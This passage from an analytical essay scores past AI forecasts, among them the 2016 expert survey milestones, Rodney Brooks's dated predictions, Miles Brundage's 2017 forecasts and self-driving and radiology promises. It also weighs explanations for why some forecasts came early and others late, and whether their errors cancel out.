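| Open, mostly language, images and music (7) | Phone banking; recognize an object after seeing one picture of it; read aloud like a voice actor; write a top-40 song; imitate a particular singer; learn a language from subtitled films; work out the physical laws of a virtual world |
| Open, games and running (7) | StarCraft; Go with no more practice games than a human; Angry Birds; all Atari games; half of the Atari games after 20 minutes' practice; a randomly chosen computer game; a 5-kilometre race against the fastest runners |

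The claim that two of the milestones have been met since 2023 is easy to defend. Even Brooks (2025), who thinks AI is badly overhyped, wrote that language models can translate between languages and produce coherent text on almost any topic.

The evidence on robots also comes from Brooks, who has built and sold humanoid robots. In January 2026 he wrote that companies' own videos usually showed a simple pinching grip at a painfully slow pace, and that none showed a robot handling several small objects at once in one hand, as people do. A robot limited to that grip and pace is far from folding clothes at a shop employee's speed or building any LEGO set. His criticism matters less for the race, which depends mostly on legs.

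A milestone marked "open" may well be feasible, because the survey was about what a leading laboratory could do within a year if it chose to, and few would now choose to build the world's best Angry Birds player. The evidence on games is mostly indirect. *hurtling through 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 finished Pokémon Red in May after about 112,000 steps over several months of play, and that the company's Fable model finished Pokémon FireRed in June in about 50 hours. That is a fast improvement, but the milestone requires novice-level play in any computer game after less than ten minutes' practice, and the models had probably been trained on a lot of text about these famous old games.

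At least 14 of the 32 milestones have arrived, counting two in mathematics. That is already more than the second group's total of 13. The first group's total will be about right if four or five of the open milestones are also feasible. Several probably are, such as recognizing an animal from a single photograph. After ten years, the researchers' total looks about right or somewhat too low, though they expected milestones much too late in some fields and too early in others.

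### Mathematics, decades early

The largest errors in the survey were about mathematics. One milestone was to match the best human entrants in the Putnam competition, a difficult contest for university students. Another was to "routinely and autonomously" come up with and prove theorems that top journals would publish. The first group's median forecasts were 35 years for the Putnam (2051) and 50 years for the theorems (2066). The second group gave each milestone a 5% chance within ten years.

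In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. According to OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026), the result implies two other central conjectures in every dimension. One is the Kakeya conjecture, which is about how little room it takes to turn a needle. Mathematicians had settled it in three dimensions only in 2025. A day after the models found the proof, it was in a form that a computer could check.

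The same month, OpenAI released hundreds of AI-generated results, as Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff mention in *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (October 2026). A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with AI, followed in November. The hypothesis concerns prime numbers and had been open since 1859.

A system that can prove open conjectures should have little trouble with contest problems that people have already solved, so the Putnam milestone arrived about 25 years earlier than forecast. The superforecasters who gave AI a 2.3% chance of an Olympiad gold medal by 2025 made a similar mistake. The theorem milestone is less clear because people had posed these famous conjectures. A strict judge could consider it unmet until AI also regularly chooses good theorems to prove. On a more generous reading, the forecast date was 40 years too late.

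In 2016, 67% of the researchers surveyed said progress in their field had been faster in the second half of their careers, and only 10% said it had been faster in the first half. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a 2025 survey in which experts still disagreed widely, this time about whether AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. These are seven famous math problems, including the Riemann hypothesis, each with a prize of $1 million. A quarter of the experts put the chance at 81% or higher, and another quarter put it at 30% or lower.

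The next table compares some of the 2016 forecasts across fields, with median dates from the first group and chances from the second.

| Milestone | Chance by mid-2026 | Median date | Outcome | Signed error (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beat the best people at Angry Birds | 90% | 2020 | Not by February 2023 | At least +3 |
| Assemble any LEGO set | 57.5% | 2026 | Not yet | At least 0 |
| Fold laundry like a shop employee | 55% | 2021 | Not yet | At least +5 |
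| Write simple Python code | 50% | 2026 | By February 2023 | −3 or earlier |
| Write a good history essay | 25% | 2023 | Between 2023 and 2026 | 0 to +3 |
| Match the best Putnam entrants | 5% | 2051 | By 2026 | About −25 |
| Prove publishable theorems routinely | 5% | 2066 | 2026, on a generous reading | −40 |

The second group thought AI was more than twice as likely to fold laundry by 2026 as to write a good school essay.

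A newer set of forecasts can soon be scored. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers, who gave several milestones, including AI building a payment processing site on its own, at least an even chance of being reached by 2028. Models already complete half of METR's software tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours, so the payment site milestone has probably been reached early.

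### Rodney Brooks's dates

In *My Dated Predictions*, Brooks (2018) observed that people tend to underestimate how long a new technology takes to spread after its first demonstration. Most of his predictions about cars and robots therefore set a date before which something would not happen, and they have mostly held up.

| Prediction of January 2018 | Date | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Robot carries a parcel from a van into a house, in a laboratory demonstration | Not before 2025 | No plausible demonstration |
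| Robot finds its way around almost any US home, in a laboratory demonstration | Not before 2026 | No demonstration |
| Electric cars make up 30% of US car sales | Not before 2027 | Under 8.5% in 2025 |
| Robot helps old people with several tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed | Not before 2028 | No reliable demonstration of even one task |
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | Not before 2028 | Waymo in 14 cities |
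| Driverless taxis with free choice of stops in a major US city | Not before 2032 | Waymo's San Francisco service has looked like this since 2024 |
| A generally agreed "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning | Between 2023 and 2027 | Language models in 2023, by his ruling |

A "not before" prediction is wrong only if the event comes early. If electric cars don't reach 30% of US sales until 2045, "not before 2027" will still have been correct. The list is therefore good evidence that Brooks was right to expect slow deployment, but poor evidence that his dates were accurate. He says he was a little too optimistic overall, and he now calls his date for electric cars "probably wildly optimistic".

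In the summer of 2026, Brooks marked several predictions as correct before their dates, including the one about 50 cities. He expected Waymo to double from five cities to ten in 2026 and could not see how it would then grow fivefold in 2027. Waymo has already reached 14 cities, so it needs to grow about 3.6-fold to reach 50. If it grows at the same rate in 2027 as it has this year, it will be in 39 cities by the end of that year. Brooks will probably still be right, but by a smaller margin than he expected.

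Brooks also judges his own predictions, and two of his rulings matter a great deal. The first is that Waymo's San Francisco service doesn't count against his 2032 date, mainly because remote staff help the cars. Brooks argues that he was predicting when companies would deliver what they were promising in 2018, and that Waymo's service differs from that, though people may be happy with it.

This would be more convincing if he used the same standard throughout. For the prediction about 50 cities, he decided to count services with remote staff. He openly said this made the test easier to pass, but he gave up nothing because he expected to be right anyway. The same standard would make his 2032 prediction wrong by eight years.

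He has a better argument in the prediction's wording, which requires "arbitrary" pickup and drop-off points. Waymo's cars choose where to pick him up and sometimes drop him half a block from his house. But this differs only slightly from an ordinary taxi and hardly justifies saying that the service has not arrived.

The second ruling is about language models. Brooks answers "No and yes" when asked whether he saw them coming. He had predicted that something big would emerge from already published research, and the key paper behind language models had come out in June 2017. He admits he had no idea what that would be, and at the start of 2023 he still thought the big thing might be a combination of neural networks and symbolic reasoning.

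The prediction was about something "beyond deep learning", though, and he explains in the same scorecard that language models are built on deep neural networks, with many more layers. Taken literally, the prediction has not come true yet. Instead, deep learning went much further than he expected. In 2018 he had also predicted that by 2020 the popular press would be reporting the end of the deep learning era.

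He does not always rule in his own favour. He had expected people to be using conversational agents with long-term memory by 2025, but in January 2026 he judged this too optimistic, because language models still had no lasting memory of their own beyond the text they were working with.

His newer predictions, for the ten years to 2036, will be harder to score. For example, he predicts that the dexterity of robots in real use will remain "pathetic compared to human hands", though he says it may improve markedly. Two people could watch the same robot in 2036 and disagree about whether he was right.

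### Where extrapolation worked

In January 2017, Miles Brundage published forecasts for the coming year and gave each a probability. A year later, Brundage (2018), in *Review of my 2017 Forecasts*, gave himself a Brier score of 0.22, slightly better than always saying 50%. His calculation includes a minor forecast that he had said he would leave out. Without it, 7 of 11 forecasts came true and the score is 0.21. The average hides large differences between kinds of forecast:

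| Basis of the forecast | Forecasts | Came true | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extending past scores on Atari games | 3 | 3 | 0.12 |
| Safe bets (no human-level AI, no human victory over AlphaGo) | 2 | 2 | 0.01 |
| Expert opinion, general impressions and other grounds | 6 | 2 | 0.33 |

The last group did worse than a forecaster who always said 50%. Brundage had trusted a few optimistic experts on speech recognition and on Montezuma's Revenge, an especially hard Atari game. He had also expected an impressive result in transfer learning, where a system uses what it learned on one task to do another, partly because many people were excited about it. He later reflected that researchers often choose problems because they are difficult and interesting, so a popular topic isn't necessarily close to a breakthrough.

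All four misses overestimated AI. Brundage saw this as a reason to be somewhat more cautious but noted that the test was lopsided. A forecast that AI would score "over 120%" at a game, for example, had no upper limit, so it could never count as an underestimate.

He based his Atari forecasts on tests of learning programs on several dozen old games, scored so that random play gets 0% and a professional game tester gets 100%. He plotted the best median score across the games over time and extended the trend with both a straight line and an exponential curve. In 2016 this gave him a range of about 190% to 250% for the end of the year, and one result landed near the bottom of the range and another near the top. He gave an 80% chance that the best median score at the end of 2017 would be between 300% and 500%. The best system, Ape-X, reached 434%.

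The mean score, which a few very high results can pull up, rose faster in 2016 than his exponential extrapolation predicted. Two of the three successful forecasts for 2017 were ranges for the same number, so the three are weaker evidence than three separate successes would be.

Marc Bellemare, an Atari specialist who helped with the review, raised the more important objection that Ape-X had used much more computing power than earlier systems. He thought that with equal computing power, none of the three forecasts would have come true. The best median score Brundage found for a system with resources similar to those of 2016 was 223%, well below his forecast range. The trend continued partly because researchers used more computing power, so anyone who extended it was also assuming, perhaps without realizing it, that researchers would keep using more.

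## Why some forecasts ran ahead and others behind

Cars, radiology and Watson disappointed people, while language models surprised them. There are four common explanations for the difference, and each implies that certain forecasts should be too early and others too late:

- People with something to sell promise it too early, while people whose pay depends on accuracy make smaller errors in no particular direction.
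- Forecasts of deployment are too early, and forecasts of test scores are too late.
- Forecasts are too early where a single mistake can kill somebody, and too late where a person can check the result and try again.
- Forecasts are too early where AI has few examples to learn from, and too late where it has plenty of text and computing power.

In the table, "yes" means that the explanation predicts the error that occurred.

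| Forecast | Error | Incentives | Target | Cost of a mistake | Data and scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla's self-driving dates | Too early | Yes | Yes | Yes | Doubtful |
| Robotaxi fleets for 2018 to 2021 | Too early | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hinton on radiologists | Too early | No | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Watson and cancer care | Too early | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| MATH and MMLU scores on Hypermind | Too late | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
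| Contest mathematics, forecasts of 2016 and 2022 | Too late | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI companies' revenue in 2025 | Too low | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Folding laundry, 2016 survey | Too early | No | No | No | Yes |
| Angry Birds, 2016 survey | Too early | No | No | No | No |

The first six rows barely help distinguish between the last three explanations, because driving and cancer treatment involve deployment, danger and scarce data all at once, and a mathematics test involves none of them. The last three rows are more informative because they break this pattern. The data and scale explanation has the most "yes" entries, but it is also the easiest to fit afterwards, because people often notice that data was scarce only once a project has failed.

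### Sellers, scientists and paid forecasters

Musk, the carmakers and IBM all stood to gain from predicting an early date. This incentive explains IBM's promises particularly well, because a senior Watson Health executive described the product much less favorably to colleagues than IBM did to customers.

This explanation fits Hinton worst, since he had no radiology product to sell. West (2025), in *Radiology Automation Does Not Generalize to Other Jobs*, suggests that his prediction was more like an offhand remark or a hope. A scientist on a stage loses little by being wrong, but that only explains why Hinton's error was large, not why he erred on the early side. Miles Brundage, who scored his own forecasts in public, also overestimated AI in all four of his incorrect forecasts for 2017.

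Paying people for accuracy doesn't prevent large errors either. Hypermind's forecasters had money at stake and still put the MATH record 38 points too low. Even people with a prize as a reason to look carefully need a method for predicting a jump like that.

### Fast use, slow effects

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the fullest argument about targets in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. By "normal" they mean that AI will change society as electricity and the internet did, profoundly but over decades. They distinguish inventing methods, such as language models, from building products with them. People and firms then have to decide to use the products, and wider use may require new laws or reorganized companies. Each stage has its own speed limits, so a sudden breakthrough in methods need not cause a sudden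 change in the economy.

Electricity is their main historical example. For nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, electricity barely showed up in productivity statistics, because factory owners gained little from it until they redesigned their factories around production lines.

Epic, a health software company, made a program that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases. The program relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics to treat sepsis, so some of its predictions in the tests repeated what doctors had already concluded. A forecaster who looked only at the test scores would have greatly overestimated how well it would work in hospitals.

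The record of AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo supports their distinction. In 2021 he published a forecast of AI up to 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor write in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that his predictions about the technology were "eerily accurate" but that those about its social effects mostly pointed in the wrong direction, as he has conceded. He made both sets of predictions at the same time, so incentives are unlikely to explain the difference in accuracy.

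Kokotajlo and his colleagues disagree with Narayanan and Kapoor about adoption. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues that the boldest users set the pace of adoption and that Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the most cautious ones. A hospital that wanted a sepsis predictor had to hold meetings, pay millions of dollars, connect the program to its records and train its staff, but a doctor who wants a chatbot's opinion can type in a question. The paper cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions.

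Narayanan and Kapoor cite another survey, in which about 12% of doctors said in 2024 that they asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% a year earlier. The two surveys evidently measured different things, and their results differ too much for either to be a safe basis for a forecast.

National figures for the US give some support to both sides. Bick, Blandin and Deming (2025), in *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025*, found that 54.6% of adults under 65 used generative AI, up 10 percentage points in a year. But according to their data series *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*, it saved workers only 2.2% of their total hours in early 2026, up from 1.6% a year before. The St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) calls adoption widespread but shallow. In more than 80% of occupations, at least a fifth of workers use AI, but in only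 40% of occupations do at least half of workers use it.

Programmers adopted AI much faster. *Agentic Much?* (2026) examined 128,018 projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and estimated that 22% to 29% had adopted coding agents, which write and change software with little supervision. These tools were only months old at the time. A follow-up, *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (2026), found traces of the agents in files about four times as often in new projects as in older ones.

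*AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 forum post, argues that such changes have already disproved some of what Narayanan and Kapoor wrote about software. They had stressed that products still need a lot of hand-written code, and the post replies that Claude Code, a coding agent, wrote about 90% of its own code. It also objects to comparing AI with personal computers, because social media, search and smartphones became widely used within years.

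In *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) now call AI adoption in software "exceptionally rapid" but maintain that its effects are slower. They cite a study of 100,000 developers in which agents increased the amount of code eightfold but the number of software releases by only 30%. They argue that people still have to decide what to build and take responsibility for what they deliver.

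Making coding eight times as fast could plausibly raise developers' total output by 30%. By the task-share formula used above for radiologists, that would happen if coding took about a quarter of their time, which is within the 9% to 61% range that earlier studies found.

AI revenue fits the target explanation worst. It measures paid use, and in 2025 it was almost twice the median forecast. "Deployment" covers both people starting to use a tool, which can take an afternoon with a chatbot, and organizations changing how they work, which may take years. The explanation works better if it is limited to organizational change, but it is still incomplete, because the capabilities of self-driving cars and radiology programs also arrived later than forecast.

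### Mistakes that someone can catch

In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation with Ajeya Cotra, Narayanan says that the consequences of errors explain much of where AI agents work well and where they don't. He finds a tool that writes research reports more useful than one that shops online, because a bad report does less harm than a bad purchase.

A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose a task takes a person $T$ minutes, checking the AI's attempt takes $c$ minutes, and the AI succeeds with probability $p$. If the person redoes every failed attempt, the AI saves time when

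$$c + (1-p)\,T < T \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad c < pT$$

If a programming task takes an hour by hand and checking the AI's attempt takes ten minutes, using the AI saves time on average when it succeeds more than one time in six. But nobody can check a driverless car's decision to brake and then redo it. If an uncaught mistake does as much damage as losing 10,000 hours of work, and the AI saves one hour per task, the AI must fail less than once in 10,000 tasks to be worth using. An AI that improves steadily may therefore become useful for programming many years before it is safe enough to drive.

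Watson fits this pattern only partly, because doctors did check its advice. But properly checking a cancer treatment ($c$) takes a specialist almost as long as choosing one ($T$), so Watson could save little time even when it was right.

The laundry-folding forecast is the worst fit for the explanation that predictions came too early where mistakes do harm or are hard to correct. It was at least five years too early, even though a badly folded shirt hurts nobody and a robot can fold it again.

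In a 2015 interview, Musk promised full autonomy in two years but also spoke of billions of rare driving situations. A problem that a forecaster knew about can explain a bad forecast only if the forecaster misjudged its size.

Even people who understood the value of checking did not always account for it in their forecasts. In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Asterisk, November 2025), Narayanan, Kapoor, Kokotajlo and two of his colleagues agreed that AI would be useful where people can reasonably verify its work. They also expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. Less than a year after the article appeared, AI was proving famous conjectures in mathematics, where a computer can check a proof. People had posed the problems, so it is debatable whether this counts as independent science, but both camps seem to have been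 too cautious.

### Plentiful text and scarce examples

Language models could learn from the vast amount of existing text, and companies could keep buying more computing power. OpenAI's models improved steadily at predicting text for more than three years. Cancer researchers had no comparable supply of linked patient records, and Watson's trainers had to invent patients to train it on.

Radiology was somewhere in between. Deena Mousa's article *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, which appeared in Works in Progress and Understanding AI, notes that few AI products exist for scans of the spine, thyroid or blood vessels, partly because labelled examples are scarce. A program's performance can also drop by as much as 20 percentage points on data from other hospitals. Of the models in 2024 whose makers reported the number of test sites, 38% were tested on data from only one hospital.

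Data can be scarce because mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor compare self-driving cars with AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. Both improve by acting and learning from the results. AlphaZero needed hours, while cars have needed over two decades, because companies could not safely gather data by putting cars that drove badly on public roads.

The AI Futures Project replies that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so the real problem is how much data AI needs. If AI learns more from each example, the limit changes. Narayanan accepts that the limit can be tested, and told Cotra that if skills from games carried over well to open-ended tasks, it would count against his view. The AI Futures Project's argument is a good reason not to treat today's pace as fixed, but forecasters can't use it to predict when the pace will change.

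Of the famous cases, Tesla's is the hardest to explain by a lack of data on rare situations. If the roughly 4 million cars with its 2019 computer each drive 10,000 miles a year, they cover 40 billion miles. A situation that occurs once in 10 million miles would come up about 4,000 times a year. Waymo carried passengers without a driver years earlier with far fewer cars, so a lack of such data can't be Tesla's main problem. Tesla may still struggle to find the useful recordings and learn the right response from them.

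Scale also explains the language-model forecasts less well than it seems to. If scale made progress predictable, the forecasters should have predicted it. The models got steadily better at predicting text, but the record score on MATH jumped, and no one could tell from that steady improvement when the jump would come.

None of the four explanations fits Angry Birds, a game that a program can play millions of times at almost no cost. Perhaps few laboratories tried very hard. Forecasters may need to predict not only how hard the tasks are but also where researchers will spend their money and effort.

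### Whether radiology is a guide to other jobs

Gans thinks radiologists' success is good news for other workers. Radiology seemed unusually exposed to AI, so if radiologists are thriving, people in less exposed jobs should be safer. He compares radiologists to a canary in a coal mine, whose survival means the air is fine, although its death could have had another cause.

West disagrees because the law protects radiologists in ways it does not protect most workers. He looked at ten randomly chosen radiology AI products and found that patients could not legally use any of them without a professional. Only one had its own billing code, and that code also required human work. Some malpractice insurers exclude harm caused by AI.

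The disagreement is about one probability. Let $q$ be the chance that radiologists would still be thriving today even if AI were about to displace people in jobs like theirs, and assume they would certainly be thriving otherwise. For someone who started out thinking displacement was as likely as not, the probability after seeing them thrive is

$$P(\text{displacement} \mid \text{thriving}) = \frac{q}{1+q}$$

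If $q$ is 10%, as Gans's argument suggests, the probability falls from 50% to 9%. If legal protection makes $q$ 80%, it falls only to 44%.

West is right that $q$ isn't small, but the law explains less than he suggests. It requires a radiologist to sign the report, but a hospital can still have each radiologist sign many more reports with AI's help. West says that falling demand should lower pay because the supply of radiologists is limited, yet average pay has risen by almost half since 2015.

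A commenter on his post also pointed out that a product may be illegal partly because it doesn't work well enough. Another commenter expected other professions to fight as hard as radiologists to keep AI out. If they succeed, radiology will be a good guide to other jobs after all, but because of professional resistance. Second Thoughts' *Short Takes #2* adds that only a few early-adopting hospitals may be enthusiastic about AI so far, or that radiologists may be better at messy tasks that nobody has studied. Employment figures alone can't show which of these explanations is correct.

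Software engineering is a better test because it has few legal barriers. Narayanan and Kapoor cite Federal Reserve economists who found that the number of software engineers in the US is still growing, but about 3 percentage points a year more slowly than it would have without AI. That is far from mass replacement, but after five years there would be about 14% fewer jobs than without AI. Radiology therefore seems a good reason not to predict that a job will vanish because AI can do its best-known task, but it is much weaker evidence that AI won't affect employment.

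### Applying the explanations to new forecasts

Tesla's latest date for unsupervised driving in customers' cars is the second quarter of 2027. Three of the explanations suggest another delay, because Tesla is selling the product, the forecast is about deployment, and mistakes can kill. Only the data explanation gives some reason to think Tesla could meet the date.

The explanations conflict more when applied to AI research. According to Asterisk, major AI companies say they will automate it by 2027 or 2028, which their incentives suggest is too early. The target explanation is less clear. The AI Futures Project argues that AI companies face little regulation and are very good at using their own products, but high scores on research tests could still come well before faster research. The consequences of mistakes suggest that the date could be about right or even too late, since a researcher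 can usually rerun a failed experiment. Data is plentiful for writing code, but much scarcer for judging which ideas will succeed after months of work.

Narayanan and Kapoor have made a forecast in the opposite direction, that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at predicting events such as elections. *AI is not normal technology* cites an extrapolation by the Forecasting Research Institute in which AI matches superforecasters by mid-2027. The target explanation implies that Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast is too cautious, because it concerns a test score. The consequences of mistakes also suggest this, since a wrong forecast in a tournament harms nobody. The lack of data supports their forecast, because important elections are rare and each gives a forecaster only one result to learn from. Incentives may matter too, as they are writing a book about AI as a normal technology.

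## Whether the two kinds of error cancel out

People who expected steady progress in AI can take comfort from this mixed record. Their argument goes like this:

1. Some forecasts, such as those about cars, radiology and Watson, put AI's achievements too early.
2. Others, such as those about language models and mathematics, put them too late.
3. The two kinds of error roughly cancel out.
4. Expecting steady progress was therefore sound on average.

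The first two statements are true, but the conclusion needs much more than that.

### The best case for cancelling

The argument that the errors cancel out is strongest when it doesn't rest on a few famous cases. In 2016 nobody could reliably tell which fields of AI would advance quickly and which would stall. Someone who expected every field to keep up its recent pace would have been too optimistic about some and too cautious about others, but perhaps about right on AI as a whole. Such a forecast could have helped a government decide how much to spend on AI research in total.

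Research on older forecasts gives some support to the idea that the two kinds of error cancel out. Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) found in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* that forecasters were as likely to put an event too late as too early. The AI researchers surveyed in 2016 also came fairly close to predicting how many milestones would be reached, though they were poor at predicting which ones.

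However, Fye and colleagues' finding concerns how often forecasters erred in each direction, not by how much. If nine forecasts are one year too late and nine are ten years too early, the two kinds of error are equally common, but the forecasts are 4.5 years too early on average.

An average can also hide large differences between fields. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, reviewed 100 innovations that the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had called very likely in 1967. Fewer than half arrived by the end of the century, but in computers and communication about 80% did. A reader in 1967 who applied the average failure rate to every forecast would have been far too sceptical about computers and communication.

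Old forecasts are also hard to score. Open Philanthropy's (now Coefficient Giving's) *How feasible is long-range forecasting?* says they are often too vague to judge, rarely come with probabilities, and usually can't be compared with those of a simple rule. It lists both of these reviews among those with many such problems.

### Whose errors belong in the average

The errors that are supposed to cancel out mostly belong to different people. Musk and Hinton predicted a break with the past. The break did not come, so anyone who had predicted that things would go on as before was right, and Musk's error should not be averaged into that person's record.

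Someone who made only persistence forecasts, which assume no change, would have correctly predicted that cars would still need drivers in 2020 and that hospitals would still need radiologists in 2021. The same person would have expected the record on the MATH benchmark to stay at about 7% in 2022, which was 43 points too low. With two errors of about zero and one large underestimate, these forecasts would have been too low on average.

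More cases wouldn't help, because a record score can only rise or stay the same. A forecast of no change can therefore be right or too low, but never too high. If a forecaster always predicts no change, the errors can't cancel, and the forecasts are too low on average if any record improves.

A defender can reply that the bold forecasts were the other kind of continuity forecast, trend extrapolation. The winning error rate on ImageNet had fallen from 28% to under 4% in five years, and people who promised driverless cars and automated radiology expected similar progress to continue. GM's president said that his 2019 date assumed the "current rate of change". Trend extrapolation also produced underestimates. Extending METR's old trend in time horizons gave about 7 hours for November 2026, but METR reported up to 27 hours that month. If one method produced both kinds of error, it is fair to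 average them.

This reply is partly right, and it is the only version of the argument in which the errors could cancel. But the ImageNet trend covered only errors on ImageNet. Extending it predicted the 2015 result fairly well but could not give a date for a robotaxi. For that, a forecaster had to know how low the error must be before a car can drive alone, and nobody knew. The forecasts about cars and radiology seem to have gone wrong mainly in inferring progress on one task from progress on another, so they provide little evidence about how well trend extrapolation works when there is a measured quantity to extend.

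### Errors on a doubling scale

Even if all the errors belong to one person, an average of zero is compatible with every date being badly wrong. For waiting times, a useful way to measure the error is in doublings:

$$e = \log_2\left(\frac{\text{actual wait}}{\text{forecast wait}}\right)$$

If an event is forecast to take 3 years but takes 6, its score is +1. If it is forecast to take 6 years but takes 3, its score is −1. The two scores average zero, even though both forecasts were wrong by a factor of two.

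The usual remedy is to also report the average size of the errors, ignoring their signs. Economists have done this for a long time. *Time Span and Predictive Accuracy*, a study of forecasts of national output and industrial production, looked at errors both in absolute terms and "with regard to sign".

The table applies the doubling scale to six AI forecasts of events that have since happened, counting waits in calendar years. The last two forecasts come from the 2016 survey, and the outcome in the last row depends on a generous reading of the milestone.

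| Forecast | Forecast wait (years) | Actual wait (years) | Error (years) | Error (doublings) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu: commercial driverless cars | 3 | 6 | +3 | +1.0 |
| GM: robotaxi fleets | 2 | 5 | +3 | +1.3 |
| Tesla: robotaxis | 1 | 7 | +6 | +2.8 |
| Hypermind: over 50% on MATH | 4 | 1 | −3 | −2.0 |
| Match the best Putnam entrants | 35 | 10 | −25 | −1.8 |
| Prove publishable theorems routinely | 50 | 10 | −40 | −2.3 |
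| Average | | | −9.3 | −0.2 |

On the doubling scale, the errors nearly cancel, and the typical event took only about 11% less time than forecast. But ignoring direction, the average error is 1.9 doublings, so the typical forecast was off by a factor of about 3.7, which is too inaccurate for planning.

The errors in the same six forecasts don't cancel at all when measured in years. A 50-year forecast can turn out 40 years too late, while a 3-year forecast can be at most 3 years too late, so the errors in the two mathematics forecasts outweigh those in the other four. Measuring errors in doublings is probably fairer for comparing forecasters, since a three-year miss matters more in a short forecast than in a long one, but someone building a factory needs to know the error in years. Whether the errors "roughly offset" therefore depends partly on the choice of scale, which is missing from the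 argument.

### Forecasts that are still open

The table leaves out every forecast of an event that has not happened yet. In December 2015 Musk predicted complete autonomy on any road in about two years. Eleven years later, the error is at least +2.5 doublings and still growing. Forecasts in 2016 put Ford's high-volume level 4 car and Lyft's switch to mostly self-driving rides five years away, and each of those errors is at least +1 doubling. Adding these three forecasts raises the average error from −0.2 to at least +0.4.

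Leaving out forecasts that are still open makes forecasters look too cautious, because the events that have already happened are mostly the early ones. Suppose someone predicts that each of ten milestones will take 10 years, and they actually take 1, 3, 5 and so on up to 19 years. The errors average zero. But after six years only three milestones have arrived, all of them early, with an average error of −7 years. Scoring only those three would suggest that the forecaster had badly underestimated AI.

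Lehmann (2025), in *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*, names this effect and tests it in a simulation of 100,000 random events, each with a deadline. The simulated forecaster knew the exact probability that each event would happen in time. When Lehmann scored the forecasts before all the deadlines had passed, even this forecaster's probabilities seemed too low.

The effect also appears in real data from Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts. In August 2024 Lehmann collected 2,018 answered yes-or-no questions. Only 35 had a deadline still in the future, such as whether the Taliban would capture the presidential palace in Kabul by September 2026. All 35 events had happened, since otherwise the questions would still have been open. Including these questions, 1.7% of the total, raised the share of events that happened by about 1.5 percentage points,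 given the same forecasts.

He proposes counting only forecasts whose deadline has passed, even if that means discarding some known answers. In the example of the ten milestones, this means waiting until year ten. The average error is still unknown then because five milestones have not arrived, but the other five have, as one would expect if the dates were neither too early nor too late.

Cotra's forecasts for 2026 show why this matters. In January she gave five tasks about an 80% chance of being within AI's reach by the end of the year, and five harder ones about 20%, so she expected AI to manage five of the ten. In mid-August, in *hurtling through 2026*, she concluded that AI was reaching such milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. It had managed four by then, counting one that it probably met and one that it met only "in spirit". At an even pace it would have managed about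 three. Progress does look somewhat fast, but the August count could include only successes, because no task could count as a failure until the year ended.

Some forecasts may stay open for decades. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes a "moving horizon" in predictions of artificial general intelligence (AI with the full range of human abilities). Forecasters tended to put it 15 to 25 years away no matter when they made the prediction, though the evidence comes from a small collection of predictions. A person who replaces the date every few years never has to admit being wrong. The old dates should stay in the record, as Musk's do in the table of Tesla's promises.

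### Which cases get counted

Small changes to the list of cases can reverse the result. Without the Tesla forecast, the average of the six resolved forecasts falls to −0.8 doublings, which means the events took about 40% less time than forecast. Without the forecast about publishable theorems, the average rises to +0.3, or about 20% longer than forecast. Either exclusion is easy to defend, because Tesla's date was partly a sales pitch and the theorem milestone is arguably still unmet.

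The weights matter as well. Musk missed about ten dates for one event, so counting each of them would make the average mostly a measure of Tesla. Errors with a shared cause also carry less information than their number suggests. If every pair of errors has a correlation of $\rho$, then $n$ forecasts are worth only as much as this number of independent ones:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

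Brooks's slide has 18 failed predictions by executives. If the correlation between their errors was 0.5, the 18 predictions carry about as much information as two independent ones. The successes of language models aren't independent of each other either. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) examined the records that people use to forecast AI and found that repeated observations relied heavily on a small number of sources, and that some benchmarks changed scale between versions. When there are only a few independent errors in each direction, whether they cancel is largely luck.

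Famous predictions are an especially bad sample. If Hinton had told his audience that radiologists would use more software in ten years, he would have been right, but nobody would quote him. Cautious forecasts that turn out wrong can become famous too, but only if someone wrote them down, and people who think a technology is irrelevant seldom make dated predictions about it.

The choice of forecasters may bias predictions in the same direction. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* argues that people who are hopeful about AI are more likely to enter the field, so experts probably expect human-level AI too soon, perhaps by decades. The argument is plausible, but it doesn't measure the bias, and it is hard to reconcile with the forecasts of researchers in 2016, who predicted mathematical milestones decades too late.

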